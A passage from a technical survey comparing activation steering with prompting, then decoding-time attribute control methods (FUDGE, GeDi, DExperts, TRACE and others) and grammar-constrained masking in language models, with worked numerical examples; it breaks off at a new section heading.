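Zhu and Zhu proved that the match still holds after any change in the query that is at right angles to two specific directions. In a head whose keys have 128 entries, the query can therefore vary freely in at least 126 dimensions. When it changes outside those dimensions, the error grows at most in proportion to the distance. An exact shift also exists for a prompt of several tokens, or when the same shift is applied to several tokens, but each extra token can reduce the number of free dimensions by one. Matching a 50-token instruction by shifting one token could leave as few as 77 free dimensions. In OLMo 3 7B, the measured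 errors likewise grew with distance and generally with the number of tokens.

The theorem assumes that the query and all the other hidden states stay fixed. In a running model, both the prompt and the shift change these from one layer to the next, so a match in one layer doesn't guarantee a match in the whole network. The proof also omits normalisation and the encoding of token positions, although the measurements included both. The shift depends on the prompt, the text and the query, so a developer can't compute it once and reuse it as a steering vector. In OLMo, the shift that came closest to matching all heads pointed partly in the same direction as an ordinary difference in means.

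Another problem is that every head in a layer reads the same hidden state. Zhu and Zhu constructed a case with two heads that can each be matched separately, but not with the same shift. The first head takes its value from the first number in the hidden state and its attention score from the second, and the other head does the reverse. The prompt gives both heads an output of −0.42. Making the first number more negative lowers the first head's value, but it also reduces the second head's attention to the token. The lowest output the two heads can share is about −0.28. An exact match is still possible in some layers, because the layer adds the heads' outputs together after another linear step, and their errors can cancel.

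### Steering only the first tokens

A prompt comes before the answer but influences all of it. Zhu and Zhu therefore tested whether steering would also work if it stopped early. Their method, Prefix Steering, changes the hidden states only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four.

Zhu and Zhu tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion on five tasks. Three were refusing harmful requests, writing positively and writing politely. In the other two, the model had to solve a maths problem and give its final answer either in a box or in plain text. They applied difference-in-means steering vectors by addition and also with COAST, which turns the hidden state to a chosen angle without changing its length. To measure lost ability, they used general-knowledge and reasoning questions for the first three tasks and the correctness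 of the maths answers for the other two.

Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control gained by steering every token, and it usually did less damage to the model's accuracy. Bao and colleagues had found a similar reduction in damage with vectors trained for a few prompt tokens, but these vectors needed no training. Steering one token generally preserved more accuracy than steering five but gave weaker control. In some settings, steering every token gave the strongest control. The strengths tested differed by factors of ten, so steering every token may work better at a strength between them.

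Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering did better on safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models tend to box mathematical answers by default, so a request for plain text has to overcome that tendency.

The effect of changing a hidden state can last until the end of a response. In the formatting tasks, the model could write up to 4,096 tokens, and the format mattered only in the last line, after all the reasoning. Changing one hidden state before the answer began could still affect that line.

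A stronger push at one token can partly make up for steering fewer tokens. If attention patterns stayed the same, adding a vector with strength $\lambda$ at a set of tokens $S$ would have the same effect on a head as adding it at one token $j$ with strength

$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} e_i}{e_j}$$

If two tokens receive a quarter and three-quarters of the attention, steering only the first would take four times the strength used to steer both. Of the strengths tested in OLMo 3 7B, the one given by this formula most closely matched steering 128 tokens. It doesn't necessarily produce the best text, because matching full steering more closely may also reproduce its damage to the text.

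Nobody yet knows why steering one token affects the tokens that follow. The cause could be the altered entries in the key-value cache or the first words of the answer, which the steered token also changes. After one steered token on a harmful request, OLMo began with "Sorry" and went on to refuse, but it might have refused after that opening even without steering. Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the generated text and restoring the original cache entries, but the experiments did not include this test.

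### Examples and steering as changes to the same odds

The attention theorem compares prompts and steering inside the network. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) compares them by their effect on the output. In this account, the model assigns a probability, or belief, to a hidden concept such as "this speaker is a narcissist". Examples in the prompt are evidence for the concept, while steering changes the prior probability, the model's belief before it has seen any evidence.

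In the earlier example, the odds of an all-positive list of reviews were 1 to 9, and three positive reviews multiplied them by 8. On this account, a steering vector that multiplies the odds by 8 does the same without examples. Using both would give odds of 64 to 9, a probability of about 88%.

With steering strength $\alpha$ and $N$ examples, the formula for the belief $P$ is

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = b + a\alpha + \gamma N^{1-\delta}$$

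Here $b$ is the log odds without steering or examples, $a$ measures the effect of the vector, and $\gamma$ measures the effect of the examples. The exponent $\delta$ makes each new example count for less than the last, a pattern earlier studies had found.

With $b = -6$, $a = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the log odds after 16 examples are $-2 + 2\alpha$. The probability is 12% without steering, 50% at strength 1 and 88% at strength 2. A modest change in strength can therefore switch the model from one behaviour to the other. Reaching 50% takes 36 examples without steering, 16 at strength 1 and 4 at strength 2.

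Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They showed the model up to 128 examples of answers from one of five personas, then asked it whether it would make certain statements. They fitted the four constants to the model's average probabilities at some steering strengths and used the formula to predict the probabilities at the others. The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the results. For predictions of the number of examples needed to reach 50%, the correlation was 0.97.

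This is strong evidence that examples and steering add up in a simple way, but only over a limited range. The concepts were either present or absent, the vectors were all differences in means, and most tests measured the probability of a single "yes" or "no" instead of scoring generated text. The pattern did not hold at large steering strengths, and steering had no clear effect on one other model, Phi-4-mini. The formula also describes only the output odds, which different internal processes could produce.

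### Similar outputs from different hidden states

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) object that the belief account overlooks a difference inside the network. They prove that a steered hidden state almost surely matches no state that any prompt can produce. Only countably many prompts exist, so their states make up only countably many points in a continuous space, and adding a steering vector to one has zero probability of landing exactly on another. Someone could choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the states would almost surely differ again at the next. In tests on three small models, the prompt whose states came closest to the steered ones was usually the original prompt.

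The proof covers only exact matches, and Mishra and colleagues leave near matches for future work. It builds on an earlier theorem that any two different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states. Two wordings of the same instruction would therefore almost surely fail to match exactly, although few people would say that they work by different mechanisms. Distance is more informative than whether the match is exact, and in Heyman and Vandeputte's test the replacement model came closer to a prompt than a reworded prompt did. The proof is also consistent with Zhu and Zhu's theorem, which concerns matching the output of an attention head rather than the hidden state of the shifted token.

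By contrast, a large steering vector at a single layer can restore the right answer without reproducing the prompt's usual change to the hidden state. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave models ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. In a second version of each prompt, they shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then tried to restore the right answer by changing the hidden state of the last prompt token. Copying the state from the correct prompt at one layer gave less than 2% of the improvement that came from copying it at that layer and all later ones. A steering vector at the same layer gave 54% of that improvement in a Qwen model and 82% in a Llama model, but the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the change the correct prompt normally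 makes there. Scaled down to the length of that change, they had almost no effect.

These results come from two combinations of model and task, chosen because steering worked well on them. They are consistent with the persona results, in which steering at every layer worked far better than steering at one. A prompt makes small changes at many layers, whereas a single-layer vector has to compensate with one large change.

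Shih and colleagues also found a hidden-state change that had the same effect as new text would. They trained a model to write down the state of a puzzle after each move, then altered the hidden state of one written token to encode a different value, leaving the token itself unchanged. The model applied the next move to the altered value 80% of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after similar changes in random directions. In the first version, a steering vector also produced the intended next state 64% of the time. But at most about 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the part of the hidden state that the first method had altered, so the two changes acted differently at that point.

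"Input" and "hidden state" are therefore best understood as names for where a signal enters the model, which doesn't determine the mechanism. The proofs establish that a shift can exactly replace a prompt token for one head and one query, and that steered states almost never match prompted ones exactly. Experiments show that a simple change can imitate a whole prompt, but they cover only a few personality traits in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A replacement trained at every layer closely follows the prompt's own effect, while a large vector at one layer can produce similar output in a different way. A developer who uses such a vector can't assume that its side effects will resemble the prompt's.

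## Reweighting the next token by its chance of leading to the attribute

Control at decoding changes only the next-token probabilities, not the prompt or the hidden states. Ideally, it would multiply each candidate token's probability by the chance that a text continuing from that token will have the attribute. That chance is hard to estimate, and decoding methods differ mainly in how they estimate it.

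### The rule and the sum inside it

The target distribution covers whole texts, but a model writes one token at a time. Let $x_{<t}$ be the text so far, $x_t$ a candidate for the next token, and $x_{\le t}$ the text with that candidate added. There are two ways to write the probability that the next token is $x_t$ and the finished text has attribute $s$:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, s)\;p(s \mid x_{<t}) = p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\;p(s \mid x_{\le t})$$

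Dividing both sides by $p(s \mid x_{<t})$ gives the rule for the next token:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, s) = p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\;\frac{p(s \mid x_{\le t})}{p(s \mid x_{<t})}$$

*Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) describes the fraction as the control signal, because it measures how the choice of token changes the chance of getting the attribute. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so a program can ignore it, multiply the other two terms and rescale the results to sum to one:

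$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, s) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\;p(s \mid x_{\le t})$$

The second factor is the expected attribute probability. Using the rule at every step produces exactly the target distribution, because multiplying the steps together cancels each denominator with the numerator from the step before, leaving $p(x)\,p(s \mid x)/Z$.

The difficulty is that the attribute belongs to the finished text, and an unfinished text can continue in many ways. The expected attribute probability is an average over all of them:

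$$p(s \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_{x_{>t}} p(x_{>t} \mid x_{\le t})\;p(s \mid x_{\le t}, x_{>t})$$

Suppose a restaurant review begins "The waiter was slow", and the continuations that make the review positive, for example by praising the meal, have a total probability of 0.2. The expected probability of a positive review is then 0.2, although the text so far is a complaint. Like $Z$, the sum over continuations has too many terms to compute directly, and each candidate token needs its own sum.

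### An example with three tokens

Suppose the text so far is "The waiter was" and the model considers only three words. The last two columns show each word's new probability when a program multiplies the original probability by the expected attribute probability, and when it multiplies by the square of the expected attribute probability.

| Next token | Base probability | Expected attribute probability | Product | Reweighted | Factor squared |
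|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| polite | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| charming | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.63 |

The products sum to 0.43, which is the chance of a positive review without control. If control stopped after this one token, reweighting would raise that chance to 0.60, and squaring the factor would raise it to 0.73. The KL divergence from the base probabilities would be 0.18 nats with reweighting and 0.57 nats with the squared factor.

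"Slow" keeps a probability of 23% because some reviews of slow waiters end well. The rule can't raise any token's probability by more than a factor of 1/0.43, or about 2.3, because the expected attribute probability is at most 1. With squaring, the increase can exceed this limit, and "charming" becomes more than three times as likely as before.

### A classifier for unfinished texts

One way to avoid computing the sum is to learn its result from data. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier to predict the attribute of a finished text from its beginning. Every prefix of a training text gets the label of the whole text. If a positive review begins "The waiter was slow", then "The", "The waiter" and each longer prefix become positive examples. If a fifth of the reviews that begin "The waiter was slow" are positive, the best prediction for that opening is 0.2. The classifier therefore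 learns the average over continuations without listing them.

This average describes the continuations in the training data, which may differ from those the language model would write. For two of their three tasks, Yang and Klein trained on text that GPT-2 had generated, which reduces the difference. At each step they scored only the 200 most likely tokens.

The poetry task needed the most planning. GPT-2 had to complete a couplet from a Shakespeare sonnet with a line that had ten syllables in the right metre, rhymed with the first line and ended a sentence. Yang and Klein assumed that metre, rhyme and sentence ending are roughly independent, so they trained a separate predictor for each and multiplied the outputs. Although the training data contained almost no correct couplets, their method produced a correct line 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and 0% for both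 unsteered GPT-2 and Plug and Play. Perplexity rose from 44 to 71. In one couplet whose first line ended in "fear", the model could have written "clear" after seven syllables, but it wrote "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth syllable and completed the rhyme.

Looking ahead helped in a comparison on topic control. A simpler method, which added a fixed bonus to the logits of words on a topic list, often repeated those words. Annotators judged 75% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic and rated their fluency at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 49% and 2.5 for the simpler method. In a separate comparison, 74% of FUDGE's texts were on topic, against 45% of Plug and Play's.

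For translation from Spanish, the aim was to make the English more formal without changing the meaning. FUDGE raised the average formality score from 0.41 to 0.48, while BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, stayed at about 22. Rewriting the translations with a style-transfer model raised formality to 0.97 but cut BLEU to below 10. FUDGE's gain in formality may be small because the method keeps most of the original distribution, or because the classifier is weak.

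### Bayes' rule over two language models

An ordinary classifier has to process every candidate token separately. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, instead used a small language model that can write in two classes, such as positive and negative, depending on the control code before the text. One pass per class gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary. If $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the probabilities under the two codes, and the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

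$$p(s \mid x_{\le t}) = \frac{P_+(x_{\le t})}{P_+(x_{\le t}) + P_-(x_{\le t})}$$

Suppose "The waiter was" is equally likely under both codes. If "charming" has a probability of 0.36 under the positive code and 0.04 under the negative code, the estimated probability that the review will be positive is 0.36/0.40 = 0.9. If "slow" has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, the estimate is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. These estimates already account for how the review might continue, because a model of positive reviews gives "slow" the probability it has at that point in reviews that turn out positive.

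The comparison also cancels features that the two classes share. Krause and colleagues trained the small model on film reviews, so it made words such as "cinematic" likely under both codes, and the ratio removed most of that preference. To test this, they generated positive text from the openings of book chapters. Annotators thought 61% of the texts looked like film reviews when the small model wrote them itself, compared with 2% when it guided GPT2-XL.

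Guidance raised the average positivity of these texts from 3.18 to 3.65 on a scale from 1 to 5 when steering toward positive text, and lowered it to 1.98 when steering toward negative text. Plug and Play reached 3.53 and 2.62, and was more than 30 times slower. In a separate test, guidance reduced toxicity from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3, with no loss of linguistic quality.

The working version of GeDi departs from Bayes' rule by dividing the log probabilities by the length of the text, raising the resulting factor to a power above 1, and removing many tokens for which the factor is low. Krause and colleagues call these steps heuristics that worked well in practice. The changes make control stronger or more stable, but the output no longer estimates the target distribution.

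### Experts and anti-experts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, also used two small models but did not turn them into a classifier. They fine-tuned an expert on text with the attribute and an anti-expert on text without it, then added the difference between their logits to those of the base model:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)$$

After the softmax, this multiplies each token's base probability by a ratio:

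$$p_{\text{new}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \left(\frac{P^+(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P^-(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The ratio compares the probabilities that two models assign to one token, and is not itself a probability. With the numbers used for GeDi, it is 0.25 for "slow", 1 for "polite" and 9 for "charming". At $\alpha = 1$ the new probabilities are 0.06, 0.13 and 0.81, whereas the exact rule gives 0.23, 0.35 and 0.42. The divergence from the base is 0.90 nats, five times as much as under the exact rule. DExperts in effect multiplies by the odds of the attribute, rather than by its probability as Bayes' rule does. Odds have no upper limit, so a very unlikely token could become far more likely. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues first restricted the choice to tokens with a reasonably high probability under the base model.

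In a test on 10,000 harmless prompts, GPT-2 Large generated 25 continuations per prompt. Without control, at least one of the 25 was toxic for 52% of prompts. DExperts reduced this to 12.8% at $\alpha = 2$, while perplexity rose from 25 to 32. Training on about 650 toxic comments and a similar amount of non-toxic text was enough to match GeDi's detoxification. The method also worked with access to only the 100 most likely tokens from a GPT-3 model, since the experts don't need the base model's hidden states.

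DExperts has had many successors. Wang and colleagues class it as contrastive decoding, a family that now includes methods that don't use specially trained experts. One of them contrasts a model's predictions with and without a piece of context to make the output depend more on that context.

### Exact forecasts from a simpler model

TRACE (Weng et al., 2025) looks ahead with a simpler model in place of the language model. In the simpler model, the sum over all continuations is easy to compute exactly.

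The simpler model is a hidden Markov model. At each step it is in one of a fixed number of latent states, which are numbered categories rather than vectors like a transformer's hidden states. It emits a token and then moves to the next state, and the probabilities of both depend only on the current state $z_t$. Its predictions about the rest of the text therefore also depend only on $z_t$. Weng and colleagues trained a model with 4,096 states on 10 million texts sampled from GPT-2 Large. Training took about 20 hours on one graphics card, and the same model can be used for every attribute.

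The classifier has to be simple too. It gives each token $x_i$ in the vocabulary a weight $w(x_i)$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights:

$$p(s \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)$$

A non-toxicity classifier gives most words weights near 1 and insults much lower ones. Let $B_t(z)$ be the expected product of the weights after position $t$, given that the Markov model is in state $z$ at that point. After the last token there is nothing left to multiply, so $B_n(z) = 1$. Working backwards from there,

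$$B_t(z) = \sum_{z'} p(z' \mid z)\left(\sum_{x} p(x \mid z')\,w(x)\right) B_{t+1}(z')$$

The inner sum averages the weight of a token emitted in the next state $z'$, and the outer sum averages the result over the possible next states.

Take a model with two states, "calm" and "angry", in which the average token weights are 0.95 and 0.6. From calm, it stays calm with probability 0.9. From angry, it becomes calm with probability 0.2. With one token left, the values are

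$$B(\text{calm}) = 0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.915, \qquad B(\text{angry}) = 0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.67$$

With two tokens left, the values are 0.82 and 0.50. The calculation doesn't list possible continuations, and the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Since the values don't depend on what the language model has written, a program can compute them once and store them.

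During generation, the Markov model also tracks which state the text is probably in. After each token it updates

$$p(z_t \mid x_{\le t}) \propto p(x_t \mid z_t) \sum_{z_{t-1}} p(z_t \mid z_{t-1})\,p(z_{t-1} \mid x_{<t})$$

The expected attribute probability for a candidate token then combines the past with the future:

$$p(s \mid x_{\le t}) \approx \left(\prod_{i \le t} w(x_i)\right) \sum_{z} p(z_t = z \mid x_{\le t})\,B_t(z)$$

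If a candidate has a weight of 0.9 and leaves the model 75% likely to be in the calm state with two tokens to go, its factor is $0.9 \times (0.75 \times 0.82 + 0.25 \times 0.50) = 0.67$. The weights of earlier tokens are the same for every candidate, so they don't affect the choice.

The next table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. The stronger version of TRACE multiplies the log odds of the expected attribute probability by a constant. For example, a multiplier of 1.8 turns a probability of 0.2 into 0.08 and 0.9 into 0.98.

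| Method | Toxic without control | Toxic with control | Perplexity without control | Perplexity with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi, as Liu and colleagues tested it | 0.520 | 0.217 | 25.5 | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 0.520 | 0.128 | 25.5 | 32.4 |
| TRACE | 0.254 | 0.026 | 25.6 | 27.5 |
| TRACE, stronger | 0.254 | 0.016 | 25.6 | 29.8 |
| TRACE on Gemma 2B | 0.23 | 0.02 | 15.8 | 17.7 |

The first four rows all use GPT-2 Large, but the uncontrolled model scored twice as toxic in the older study. The scores come from an online service, Perspective API, which may have changed between the studies. Comparing TRACE's 0.026 directly with DExperts' 0.128 therefore exaggerates TRACE's advantage. Relative reductions are a fairer comparison, and they still favour TRACE, which cut toxicity by 90%, compared with 75% for DExperts.

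Weng and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Large with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to prefer one text over another. The trained model's continuations were as non-toxic as TRACE's but less varied. On Gemma 2B, TRACE's continuations were both less toxic and more varied than the trained model's.

TRACE adds only about 10% to generation time, and a new attribute needs only new token weights. For 76 fictional and historical characters, fitting the weights took about three seconds per character, using around 300 examples each. TRACE scored higher than a role-playing instruction for most of them, but the scores came from the same classifiers that had guided the text. The example outputs are less convincing. When asked to define freedom as Thor, Gemma used the right vocabulary, mentioning Loki, Odin and a "mighty Norse god", but the answer doesn't sound like Thor speaking.

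### Errors on unfamiliar prefixes

All four methods can misjudge an unfinished text, and the risk is greatest when the classifier was trained only on finished texts. Reward models, which score responses by how much people would prefer them, can have the same problem. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) warns that a reward model trained on full responses may not score partial ones properly, and proposes training on prefixes, as FUDGE does.

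Prefix training also has a weakness, because a dataset usually contains only one or a few continuations of each prefix (*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, 2025). If a prefix has a 0.2 probability of leading to the attribute but only one continuation in the dataset, its label is either 0 or 1. The classifier has to estimate the probability from similar prefixes, but control can lead the model to write prefixes unlike any in the training data.

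TRACE's weak point is that its Markov model retains little about the prefix. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, compared the model's predictions after "they fired the coach after just one" and "they fired the employee after just one". The predictions were almost identical, although "season" and "game" should be much more likely after "coach". The model's current state holds everything it retains about a prefix, so the information shared between past and future can't exceed the logarithm of the number of states, which is 12 bits for 4,096 states.

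Learning to Look Ahead solves this by using the language model's hidden state to predict which latent state the text is in. The Markov model then forecasts the rest as before, so the stored values remain usable. A single linear layer is enough for the prediction, and the total overhead is 14%. The hybrid's perplexity on continuations was 10 to 15% lower overall and 60% lower for the next token.

The effect on detoxification was much smaller. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 0.016 to 0.015, and the average of the highest toxicity scores fell from 0.163 to 0.152. The plain Markov model may already have been good enough for this test, because insults are often recognisable without much context. An attribute that depends more on the subject of the text would be a better test of the improved forecasts. The new method also keeps the 12-bit limit, since it changes how the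 state is chosen but not how much information it can hold.

### Rare attributes

Reweighting depends on the ratios between expected attribute probabilities, and these ratios are hard to estimate when the probabilities are all small. If the true values for two candidate tokens are 0.001 and 0.002, the second should gain twice as much weight as the first. A classifier that gives 0.002 to both is wrong by at most 0.001, which hardly affects its accuracy, but it provides no control over the choice between them.

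Estimating a token's chance of leading to the attribute by sampling continuations takes a lot of computation when the attribute is rare. If one continuation in 1,000 has the attribute, 100 samples will contain no example of it about 90% of the time.

Weng and colleagues reduced the problem by modelling the absence of a rare property and measuring errors on a logarithmic scale. Predicting 0.5 for a text whose true non-toxicity is 0.1 then gives an error about seven times as large as predicting 0.5 when the truth is 0.9. This gives the few toxic texts more weight in the classifier's training. The method suits avoiding something rare, which needs only a small change to most texts.

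Getting a model to produce text it rarely writes requires a larger change to its token probabilities. Liu and colleagues tested this with prompts for which all 25 of GPT-2's continuations had been negative. With DExperts, 36% of the new continuations were positive, compared with 94% for neutral prompts. When they used only the negative anti-expert, with the base model in place of the positive expert, 4% were positive. Making negative tokens less likely is not enough when the model has few positive alternatives to choose from.

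### Too much weight

With exact values for a yes-or-no attribute, applying the next-token rule at every step would give every finished text the attribute, so the rule would need no extra strength. The 0.60 in the three-token example applies when control stops after one word. Developers raise the factor to a higher power because their estimates are imperfect, which makes the unmodified rule control too weakly.

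Yang and Klein chose not to raise the factor to a power, since that departs from the Bayesian rule. In the example, going from no control to the exact rule raises the expected attribute probability by 0.17 and the divergence by 0.18 nats. Squaring the factor raises the probability by another 0.13 but adds 0.39 nats of divergence. At very high powers, the model always writes "charming", the expected attribute probability reaches 0.9, and the divergence reaches 1.61 nats.

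Heavy weighting may explain why GeDi's perplexity reached 60 in the detoxification test. Liu and colleagues found that DExperts' text became steadily more positive and less fluent as they increased the strength. They chose a strength of 3.2 for sentiment because beyond that point fluency fell faster than sentiment improved.

A fixed power also ignores the fact that some words matter more than others. After "The waiter brought us a bowl", the next word is almost certainly "of", and pushing the model towards a cheerful alternative would damage the grammar. After "The soup was", there are many acceptable words. Shin, Kim and Ko (2025), in *ECO Decoding*, therefore vary the strength with entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is low when one token dominates and high when many are plausible:

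$$e = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

They compute one entropy $e_{\text{LM}}$ from the language model's top candidates and another, $e_s$, from the classifier's scores for the same candidates. Each distribution gets a weight that grows as its entropy falls:

$$p_{\text{new}}(x_t) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t})^{\,1 + \frac{1}{1+e_{\text{LM}}}}\; p(s \mid x_{\le t})^{\,\lambda\left(1 + \frac{1}{1+e_s}\right)}$$

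Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the classifier's entropy is 1, which gives it a weight of 1.5. If the language model is nearly certain, with an entropy of 0.2, its weight is 1.83 and it has more influence than the classifier. If the language model's entropy is 3, its weight drops to 1.25 and the classifier has more influence. Shin and colleagues found that prepositions and punctuation tended to have lower entropy than nouns and adjectives, which supports using entropy to decide where control is safe.

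They added this scheme to existing methods and adjusted the overall strength $\lambda$ to keep grammar scores about the same. On everyday dialogues with a model of 176 million parameters, FUDGE's accuracy rose from 77.0% to 81.0% for emotion and from 41.1% to 46.4% for dialogue acts, such as asking a question or making a commitment. The gains did not consistently grow or shrink with model size. With a different base method, emotion accuracy on the same dialogues rose by 2.9 points for the small model but only 0.2 points for Llama 2 7B, to 75.7%, compared with 76.3% from simply prompting Llama 2 for the emotion. On conversations about bookings and travel, the larger model gained more (2.7 points versus 1.3).

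### Attributes that no single word carries

TRACE can compute its sum exactly only because its classifier multiplies separate weights for each token. Many attributes depend on how words combine. If "terrible" has a weight of 0.3 and "not" has a weight of 0.9, then "terrible" multiplies the score by 0.3 and "not terrible" multiplies it by 0.27. Weights can't exceed 1, so adding a word can never raise the score, even when it reverses the meaning.

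Weng and colleagues fitted both kinds of classifier to the same toxicity scores. The cross-entropy loss, for which lower is better, was 0.386 for the product of weights and 0.007 for a neural network. TRACE still reduced toxicity sharply, which suggests that an exact forecast with a crude classifier can control text well when the attribute depends largely on certain words. TRACE would probably do worse on sarcasm. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* gives the example "he's got some attitude!", which sounds snarky although none of its words is snarky on its own.

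That paper's method, SConE, keeps the neural classifier and approximates the sum instead. For each likely next token, it drafts one continuation $y$ and considers the sentences close to it, in which other words could replace the drafted ones. It calculates the average embedding $\bar{e}$ of these sentences, then uses the classifier's gradient to estimate their average score from its score for the draft:

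$$p(s \mid x_{\le t}) \approx \phi(y) + \nabla\phi(y) \cdot \big(\bar{e} - e(y)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the classifier's score and $e(y)$ is the embedding of the draft. If the draft scores 0.3 and the gradient term is 0.1, the estimate is 0.4. One draft provides information about many similar continuations, and the classifier can account for how words combine. The approximation is reliable only near the draft, so a continuation that goes in a different direction has little influence on the estimate. In tests on toxicity, sentiment and topic, SConE's outputs had the requested attribute with a probability above 95%, with no loss of quality as measured by perplexity.

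## Enforcing hard rules and sampling whole texts

A program can only estimate an attribute such as sentiment before a text is finished, but it can often tell for certain that the text has broken a hard rule such as valid JSON, because no continuation can repair an earlier missing comma. Masking gives zero probability to every token that would make a valid text impossible. This guarantees that a finished text has the right form, but it can also make some valid texts far more likely than they should be. Several methods correct this by sampling and weighting whole texts.

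### Masking with a grammar

Developers usually write the rule as a context-free grammar, a list of instructions for building valid texts from symbols. For example, a grammar for restaurant ratings in JSON, such as `{"stars": 4}`, can define a rating as `{"stars": ` followed by a digit from 1 to 5 and a closing brace. An instruction can refer to itself, so a grammar can allow lists within lists to any depth and still require a closing bracket for every opening one.

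As the model writes, a parser keeps a record of which instructions are unfinished and which symbols can come next. This record is the parser's state. Before each token, the program uses it to find the set $V_t$ of tokens after which a valid text is still possible. It removes all other tokens and rescales the rest:

$$q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{L_t} \ \text{ for } x_t \in V_t, \qquad L_t = \sum_{v \in V_t} p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

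After `{"stars": `, the model might give "4" a probability of 0.4, "5" 0.2 and "four" 0.4. Masking removes "four", which leaves a total of $L_t = 0.6$. The probability of "4" rises to 0.67 and that of "5" to 0.33.

Finding the allowed tokens is complicated because the model's tokens don't line up with the grammar's symbols. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a language for operations on binary numbers, with operators called bvand, bvlshr and bvor. After the model has written "b" and "v", the parser's state hasn't changed, because no operator is complete, but a second component, the lexer, tracks the characters of the unfinished symbol. All three operators are still possible, so "a", "l" or "o" can come next but "x" can't. A single token can also cover several symbols, such as a closing quotation mark and a brace. According to *Flexible and Efficient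 Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, this mismatch meant that earlier tools needed either slow checks at every token or long preparation for each new grammar.

### Valid form, wrong content

The guarantee applies only to finished texts. If the model reaches its length limit after `{"stars": `, the output isn't valid JSON, even though the mask allowed every token.

The guarantee also doesn't cover content. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, asked a model with 1.5 billion parameters to schedule a 30-minute meeting with Leo. With masking, the model wrote a valid calendar entry with the right date, time, attendee and topic, but a duration of 180 minutes. A calendar program would accept the entry and book a meeting of the wrong length.

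Ray also gave three small models simple problems in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects. Masking made all outputs valid, compared with 61.5% when a prompt asked for JSON. But the share that were both valid and correct was 12% with the prompt and 11% with masking, so counting only parsing errors would have overstated the benefit of masking.

### How masking distorts the distribution

The exact next-token rule multiplies each token's probability by the expected attribute probability, here the chance that the finished text will be valid. Masking treats this chance as 1 whenever it is above zero.

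*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed the consequences with a grammar for strings of five binary digits. The grammar allows 00000 and any string that starts with 1. In the version that Özgü and colleagues use, the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step. Each of the 32 possible strings then has a probability of 1/32, so each of the 17 valid ones should get 1/17. With masking, the first digit is still 0 half the time, because one valid string starts with 0. The mask then allows only zeros, so the model writes 00000 half the time.

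The exact rule would avoid this by weighting each first digit by the chance that an unmasked model then finishes with a valid string. That chance is 1/16 after a 0, while a string that starts with 1 is certain to be valid, so the rule gives 0 a probability of 1/17.

The two results differ in when the rescaling happens. Masking rescales at every step, which is local normalisation. The target distribution rescales once over all complete texts, which is global normalisation. For a valid text $x$, these give

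$$\text{local: } q(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\prod_t L_t}, \qquad \text{global: } p(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the total probability of all valid texts, here 17/32.

| Text | Base probability | Product of the $L_t$ | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| Each string starting with 1 | 1/32 | 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 |

At each of the last four steps of 00000, the mask removes half the probability and local normalisation doubles what remains. Masking therefore favours a text more the more often it comes close to breaking the rule.

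Real models can show the same distortion. When Park and colleagues asked the open model Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1, it complied about 90% of the time without the grammar. With masking, only 30% of its strings ended in 1, because the model often began with 0 and the grammar then forced it to write 00000.

Masking can't change the probability of any outcome by more than $1 - Z$. Since no $L_t$ exceeds 1, masking never makes a valid text less likely, and any probability that valid texts gain must come from the invalid ones, which have $1 - Z$ in total. In the example, $1 - Z$ is 15/32, and 00000 gains all of it. If a prompt already gets a model to write valid JSON 99% of the time, masking can change the share of correct answers by at most one percentage point.

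### Rejecting, reranking and weighting finished texts

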